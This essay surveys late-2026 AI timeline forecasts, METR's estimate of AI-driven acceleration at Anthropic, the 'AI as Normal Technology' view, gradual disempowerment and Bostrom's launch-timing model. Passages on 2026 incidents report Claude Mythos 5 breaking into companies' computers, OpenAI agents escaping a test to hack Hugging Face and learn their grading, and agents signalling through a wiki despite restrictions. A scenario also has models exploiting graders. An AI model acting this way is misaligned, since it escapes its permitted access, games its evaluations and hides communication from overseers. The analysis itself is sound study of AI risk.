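That calculation assumes that one ratio holds throughout, and the record gives little reason to think it will. AI 2027 bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warns that everything later is much less certain. Its correct predictions so far are mostly ones that didn't require an intelligence explosion. The harder predictions begin in January 2027, when in the scenario Agent-2 triples the speed of research on algorithms.

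## Forecasts at the end of 2026: how long the interval may last

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project still judged that AI progress was slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*. Three months later, it concluded that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to take over AI research during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

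### The milestones and the dates

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the entire range of human thought, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory. Legg gives a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after that milestone (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In November 2026, Digg reported a higher estimate from Legg, a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

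Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, means something close to full AGI. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he has proposed training a system only on knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

The AI Futures Project uses two other milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It might still be poor at other work, such as law. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

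The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similar stages in mind. He describes giving up a forecast that put superintelligence most of a decade away in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz gives his own estimate in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) and reports one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

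| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 25 November | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | Judgement |
| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | Judgement |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Trends, a computer model and judgement |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
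| Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months | Argument from AI's record in mathematics and at AI companies |
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | The same |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
| Christiano | November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Judgement and a concrete scenario |
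| Erdil | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Judgement |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Judgement |

The dates contradict each other less than they appear to. Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is consistent with his median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before then above 50%, and he and Erdil agreed that the difference was not huge.

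Forecasters can also disagree when their forecasts look alike. Legg puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean 2030 to 2033 if minimal AGI arrives in 2027. Hassabis expects something similar in 2028 or 2029, but gives no probability for that range. The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would not prove their forecasts wrong.

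The point that matters most for the interval is when an AI system could take control, and Christiano's milestone is the closest to it. A SAR might be able to take control itself, or it might only build the system that can.

### How a faster pace shortens the wait

Suppose that at the old pace of progress, counting from December 2026, minimal AGI is two years away, a SAR four years and TED-AI six. These figures are invented to illustrate how a speed-up changes the dates.

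| Pace of progress | Minimal AGI | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old pace | December 2028 | December 2030 | December 2032 |
| Twice the old pace | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Twice the old pace now, doubling every year | September 2027 | March 2028 | July 2028 |

In the last row, the pace after t years is 2 × 2ᵗ. The total progress by then, measured in years at the old pace, is:

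2 × (2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2

This reaches four after about 15 months, which gives the date for the SAR.

The four years between minimal AGI and TED-AI shrink to two if progress stays at twice its current pace, and to about ten months if the pace keeps doubling. The choice of milestone therefore matters much less to someone who expects an intelligence explosion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026),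 METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of ordinary progress in one year.

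Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. METR estimates roughly a doubling for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. In the example above, the four years to a SAR would shrink to 37 months at 1.3 times the old pace and to 16 months at three times.

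Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change in pace. That explanation is hard to defend once unreleased internal models are included.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

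Readers cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work. That check would have helped show whether safety research was getting a fair share of the new AI labour.

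The published test scores are evidence of some acceleration but leave its size very uncertain. METR's judgement deserves extra weight because its staff saw the unpublished evidence and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial speed-up. But the tests cover tasks with clear answers, and they have fewer and fewer questions left that Anthropic's models cannot already answer.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

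Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain for the people doing research. Her argument starts from effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress.

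Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and there are no extra chips, a threefold speed-up requires the researchers' labour to be worth nine times as much, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easy ideas run out, while Anthropic's staff reported about twelve.

Staff reports are unreliable because people tend to overestimate how much a new tool helps them. The amount of code is easier to measure. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that this would at least double a researcher's total output if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

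### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that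 those models had already crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended securities filing that it had. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and METR's estimate is better evidence of the current pace of progress.

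### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's computer model works in six steps:

1. The forecasters choose a milestone. The first is an automated coder, AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep.
2. They measure progress in effective compute, so a tenfold gain in training computation counts the same as a tenfold gain from better algorithms.
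3. They estimate how much effective compute the milestone needs. One method plots the length of tasks that AI can complete against effective compute, then extends the trend to the length they think an automated coder must handle.
4. They project the growth in effective compute from trends in chips and human researchers.
5. They add automation. More capable AI writes more of the code and chooses better experiments, so algorithms improve faster and effective compute grows faster. A new algorithm only helps after the company has trained a model with it, which slows the loop.
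6. They run the model many times, drawing uncertain inputs from ranges that each forecaster has chosen. The spread of results gives a probability for each date, which the forecaster then adjusts by judgement.

Nobody knows how long a task an AI must complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any length would be enough. By August 2026 the forecasters therefore gave more weight to coding speed-up, how much faster programmers work with AI. They used revenue as a third guide.

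The simplest version of the speed-up method tracks the gain over working without AI, which is the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were that the speed-up was 2×, that it had to reach 20×, and that the gain was doubling every five months. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until about May 2028.

The wait would be nine months given a starting point of 4×, which Anthropic's staff reported in April, and a doubling time of 3.5 months. It would be 33 months with Kokotajlo's doubling time and a starting point of 1.2×, the top of the range in an earlier METR study. Much of the uncertainty about the length of the wait therefore comes from uncertainty about how useful AI is now.

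METR's report then revealed a problem with the model. Lifland and colleagues infer from the report that AI is speeding up overall progress by 1.7×, but less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They therefore kept only the runs that matched the new figure and compared the result with simpler methods.

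| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments), extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
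| Trend in the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2× in May, moved the model's date later. Keeping only the runs that fit is sensible if the forecasters chose the wrong inputs, but it does not fix a model that omits something important. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. Several of the methods rely on the METR estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

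### The case for a longer interval

AI may speed up only some steps of research. Suppose that coding and analysis take 80% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 20%. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the wait for experiments would limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

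Deployment could take longer still. The podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. On this view, very capable AI is one of many changes needed to transform the economy.

That is a good reason to expect full automation to take a long time, but a weaker one to expect a long interval, because a company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or farms to change. The limits on chips and experiments apply more directly to the interval. AI could ease them by choosing better experiments, and early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts at this on tasks with checkable answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next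 year, but the details are redacted.

Patel answers the sceptics with an example from mathematics. AI was struggling with school competitions in 2024, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. It did this largely by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel argues that AI companies need exactly these strengths, since they care much more about whether a new training method works than about why. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

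Some sceptics say that AI is not changing their own jobs on anything like this scale. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that the models are still held back by weak learning abilities and cannot yet automate all white-collar work. The forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs. That is plausible for improving a test score, but less certain for deciding which large experiment should get months of a company's computing power, where feedback is slow and mistakes are expensive.

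### When alignment might be solved

None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for solving alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

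McAleese's 2022 guess about the pace of alignment research implies a much longer wait, about fifty years, before the risk falls to 1 in 1,000. The guess does not account for automated research.

Alignment is harder to forecast than capability because it has no equivalent of AECI to extrapolate and researchers disagree about what would count as a solution.

A simple model shows how much the missing date matters. Suppose advanced AI and a solution to alignment arrive independently, each with a constant chance per year. If their median waits are a and b years, the median length of the interval is ab/(a + b), and the chance that alignment is solved first is a/(a + b).

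| Median wait for advanced AI | Median wait for alignment | Median length of the interval | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 1.3 years | 33% |
| 2 years | 20 years | 1.8 years | 9% |
| 14 years | 4 years | 3.1 years | 78% |
| 14 years | 20 years | 8.2 years | 41% |

If advanced AI is about two years away, changing the alignment estimate from four years to twenty adds only six months to the interval but cuts the chance of a solution arriving in time from a third to less than a tenth. The capability forecasts can therefore give a rough idea of how long a short interval would last, but almost no idea of how it would end. If advanced AI is fourteen years away, as it would be if Erdil's date for full automation were right, the alignment estimate also affects the length a great deal.

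Automated researchers could shorten both waits, so the two are not really independent. If Patel's argument is right, they would probably shorten the wait for advanced AI more, because much of alignment lacks checkable answers. Suppose the wait is initially 14 years for advanced AI and 20 for alignment, and AI makes capability research four times faster and alignment research twice as fast. Alignment then arrives ten years sooner, but its chance of coming first falls from 41% to 26%.

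## AI as normal technology: no distinct interval and no single end

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions stay in control. They doubt that the arrival of advanced AI will be a datable event, which is how most forecasters treat it even though they disagree about the date.

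If "AI as Normal Technology" is right, alignment is part of the routine work of making machines safe, which continues for as long as people use them. The idea of an interval is then mistaken, because alignment is not a problem that researchers must solve once, before a deadline.

### Why adoption takes decades

A new AI capability affects the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits gradually change to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, so a research breakthrough does little to speed up the later stages.

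"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. The game-playing program AlphaZero learnt chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because learning by trial and error risked crashes.

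*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) applies the argument to software engineering. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would do only 1.5 times as much work.

Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks and be useful for those, or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task and be nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

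None of this requires AI progress to slow down. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This separates them from people who simply expect long timelines.

### Control without alignment

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a process in which AI systems become more capable, gain power through that capability, and use the power against human interests. Alignment researchers mostly work on the last step, trying to give powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend intervening earlier, by limiting the power that any system gets.

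Engineers already have many ways to supervise AI systems. They can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They can also follow the security rule of "least privilege" and give a system only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a growing share of human work.

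"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the market will often reward caution. Waymo, the most cautious of the four self-driving car companies it compares, became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But the paper acknowledges that this did not happen with social media, because a social harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car.

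Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that a robot that ignored traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly would fail its first trials, long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A deceptive system might pass those trials, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

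The break-in by Claude Mythos 5 counts partly against this account, because nobody had decided that the model had earned access to real companies' computers, and Anthropic's tests and monitoring both proved weak. But a properly closed internet connection would have prevented the break-in, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary safeguards of this kind. The incident supports their choice of safeguards more than their confidence that people will use them properly.

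"AI as Normal Technology" also excludes military AI from its argument, because military AI's capabilities are classified and its dynamics are different. This is a large exception, since governments competing for military advantage may have the strongest reasons to give AI systems power quickly.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of many similar ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their estimates vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend that policymakers prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, across many possible futures.

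Their general name for this approach is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts the measures into four groups:

- **Protecting society generally**, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, through research funding, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government.
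- **Preparing for AI harms**, with early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI widely**, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

The first three should help whatever happens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously.

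"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, the policy of trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. It argues that the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. If the policy succeeded, thousands of businesses might rely on one model, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all, as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers outside the AI companies would be able to study the models, and a leak could catch everyone unprepared.

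MIRI's draft treaty is an extreme case of what Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes extraordinary measures as those that act on harms that have not yet happened, restrict people not responsible for them, or bypass normal lawmaking. Even nuclear nonproliferation, which had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and some military force. Kapoor and Narayanan are less critical of testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

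This programme's weak point is speed. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Defenders often do, and a hospital that needs ten years to adopt an AI diagnostic tool may also be slow to adopt AI security software. If rivals can match the leading models within months, as the same essay says, slow adoption delays the defences more than the attacks. A misaligned AI that broke into computers would have the same advantage as a human attacker. The essay also acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

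### The events of 2026

In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but objects to assuming that it would automatically lead to superintelligence. A company might automate the search for faster and cheaper models, where a computer can check each attempt, without producing AI that has human creativity. Even very creative AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

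He illustrated the gap in creativity with a remark by Dwarkesh Patel and said that AI seemed nowhere close to finding surprising connections between unrelated fields. By November, Patel was pointing to the Millennium Prize problem that AI had solved partly by connecting neighbouring fields. One success in mathematics, where others can check a proof, does not refute Narayanan's point about judgement, but it shows that arguments based on what AI cannot yet do may become outdated within months.

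In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to the summer's break-ins with what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In other tests, agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions. Better security could have closed those routes, but supervisors who rely on separate agents to check one another have a new reason to worry.

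Later in September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. In a note about it, Narayanan predicted that even complete automation of individual tasks would cause no sudden change. People would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would keep them in control. He made an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors without people. He wrote that the "balance of agency can break" in such a loop, and that regulators should pay more attention to it than to the amount of computation used in training.

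This exception brings back something much like the interval. Before closing the loop, people would need good evidence that the AI inside it was trustworthy, because afterwards they might be unable to correct a mistake. Closing the loop would at least be a choice, since a company would normally know that it had stopped reviewing its AI's research, whereas it could cross a capability threshold without noticing. But a company that kept reviewing might fall behind a competitor that did not, which is the same problem that the safety team in *AI 2027* fails to overcome.

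Critics have concentrated on safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is so far normal in its effects on jobs and growth but not in its risks, because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. This position is consistent, since evidence about factories and offices does not bear on what a system could do if it escaped.

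*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Even if so, that is not evidence that the essay is wrong. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had earlier challenged the essay's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. He argued that there is no particular reason evolution would have brought humans near the limit of what is possible.

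Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their AI as Normal Technology guide that human ability comes from training and tools, including AI tools, and not from biology. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because a team allowed to use the best AI can always match it by copying its answer.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI from its speed and scale. Someone might agree that AI will automate AI research, for example, but expect the process to take twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement is harder to treat as one about speed or scale, because they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They warn that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

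### If progress stalls

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (July 2025) describes five scenarios to help policymakers test their plans. The scenarios differ in whether automated research speeds up AI progress and whether one actor dominates, and each has two endings.

In "Big AI", five American companies sell capable agents that still need human oversight. The companies either share the market with European rivals or grow strong enough to defy governments. In "Diplomacy", alarming incidents prompt a pause, which leads either to a licensing system that makes AI safe but favours a few firms, or to a breakdown of trust between the great powers. The scenarios about an arms race and a take-off have more in common with *AI 2027*.

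Only the "Plateau" scenario removes the deadline. Developers run out of good training text and turn to automatic graders, but the models learn to exploit the graders instead of mastering the tasks. A trade war and a weak economy frighten investors. By late 2026 progress has flattened, and in early 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as was used for any public model.

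In the first ending, the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but people keep using the tools they have, and by 2029 AI seems like just another technology. In the second ending, the run works, and a rival matches it four months later. The rival releases its model openly with protections against misuse, but outsiders break them by December 2027. Automated hacking then overwhelms small companies and local governments.

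The predicted stall has not happened on schedule. METR's evidence from Anthropic points to faster progress in late 2026, at least on well-specified tasks. The same obstacles could still appear later, especially in work that can't be graded automatically.

If AI progress stalled before alignment was solved, safety research would become easier in one respect, because the systems under study would stop changing. But a crash in AI investment could take away its funding. Suppose a stalled field has a 5% chance each year of finding the idea that restarts progress, and alignment needs another twenty years of work. Researchers then have a 36% chance of finishing before progress restarts. If lost funding halves their speed, they need forty years and the chance falls to 13%.

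Progress might also restart abruptly. Chips would probably keep improving for other uses. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, developers could buy sixteen times as much for the same money after a ten-year stall. Governments that had dismantled their safety institutes during the stall would have little time to rebuild them. A plateau is therefore most valuable if people treat it as a delay of unknown length.

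### Losing influence without a takeover

Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if every system were aligned. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how such a future could come about without anyone intending it, and why it might be permanent.

They start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice matter, but so does the fact that economies have so far needed workers and armies have needed soldiers. If AI replaces human labour, institutions lose that reason to look after human interests.

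A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so even reluctant firms follow. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If output grows tenfold while total wages stay the same, workers can buy as much as before, but their share of output falls from 60% to 6%. Businesses then have much less reason to make what workers want.

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, administration and defence, which gives citizens leverage. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as officials and police could ignore protests more safely. An essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays* describes a closely related idea, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse", in which elites no longer need most people's work or consent.

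Cultural ideas have always had to spread through human minds, which limits how badly they can harm the people who hold them. If AI systems write most of the stories and arguments and provide much of people's companionship, ideas can spread because they suit those systems or the businesses behind them. People might even come to regard human control as old-fashioned or unfair.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Wealthy AI-run businesses can lobby the state and pay for culture that defends them, while voters who object have less money and cannot threaten to strike. This could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks, so aligning individual systems would not be enough. The first of the seven endings, in which researchers solve alignment in time, could therefore still go wrong later.

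One objection is that people would still own the companies, so the result might be extreme inequality among humans, with a few very powerful owners, rather than everyone losing power. But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it, and owners who cannot understand their AI's advice may control very little in practice.

Others expect people to notice and react, because the process would take years, falling wages would anger voters, and trustworthy AI advisers could warn people where events were heading. Awareness would help, but competition between firms and between countries would continue, and any firm or country that kept humans in charge where that was less efficient would be at a disadvantage.

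The objection that most limits the theory of gradual disempowerment is that it depends on how capable AI becomes. If Narayanan is right that people will move into specifying and supervising AI's work, they will keep much of their leverage. If AI can do nearly everything, it may be able to seize power outright, and could do so before people are gradually disempowered. Gradual disempowerment is most likely if AI can do most work and is obedient enough, or divided enough, not to seize power.

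### Observations that would separate the views

| View | Would favour it over a sharply bounded interval | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | AI does nearly all the research tasks at leading companies for a year or more without a further jump in progress | A company closes the research loop and progress accelerates sharply |
| Plateau | Several companies train much larger models and gain little, including on tasks without clear answers | A new method quickly restores fast progress |
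| Gradual disempowerment | Wages and taxes on work shrink as shares of a growing economy, and attempts to reverse this fail | People keep overruling AI systems even when it costs them money |

Employment figures cannot show in time which view is right. Low unemployment in 2026 fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but it is also compatible with an intelligence explosion in 2027, which would begin inside an AI company before most employers had changed anything. The earliest useful evidence would come from AI companies' own research, and the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that outsiders may see little of it.

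## Nick Bostrom: how long it is worth waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that advanced AI will arrive on a particular date. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes a single launch date for simplicity and asks which date would be best for people alive today.

About 170,000 people die every day, so many people would die during a delay even if nothing went wrong. A superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save everyone still alive when it arrived. Bostrom therefore compares launching one to risky heart surgery and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it, and may also die while waiting for a more skilful surgeon.

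Bostrom counts only people who already exist, an approach he calls a person-affecting perspective. Models that count future centuries, like those in the debate about the time of perils, give far more weight to extinction. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launch now or never

Suppose the only choice is to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone, L₀ the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence and L₁ the life expectancy after a successful launch. Launching increases life expectancy if:

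(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L₁ he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

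This result needs several assumptions:

- Superintelligence stops ageing soon after launch, and everybody gets the treatment.
- A failed launch kills everyone at once, and nothing worse than death can happen.
- The thousandth year of life is worth as much as the first.
- Medicine without superintelligence does not extend life much.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit on acceptable risk would fall to 33%. If it added the full amount but only one person in ten got the treatment, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit 77%. That limit is based on the average, even though nine people in ten would risk their lives without gaining any extra years.

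### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The catastrophe risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion, s, each year. The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if the launch comes after t years, is:

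(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where k = −ln(1 − s)

With no safety progress, k is zero and p* is still 97%. If the risk falls by 10% of its level each year, p* is about 19%. The next table uses that rate and an initial risk of 50%.

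| Launch after | Catastrophe risk at launch | Still alive at launch | Survive the launch too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 62% |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 64% |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 57% |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 46% |

After thirty years the launch is nearly safe, but more than half of the people it could have saved are dead.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, including these:

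| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the bottom left cell. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

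A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast and usually pointless if it is very slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch.

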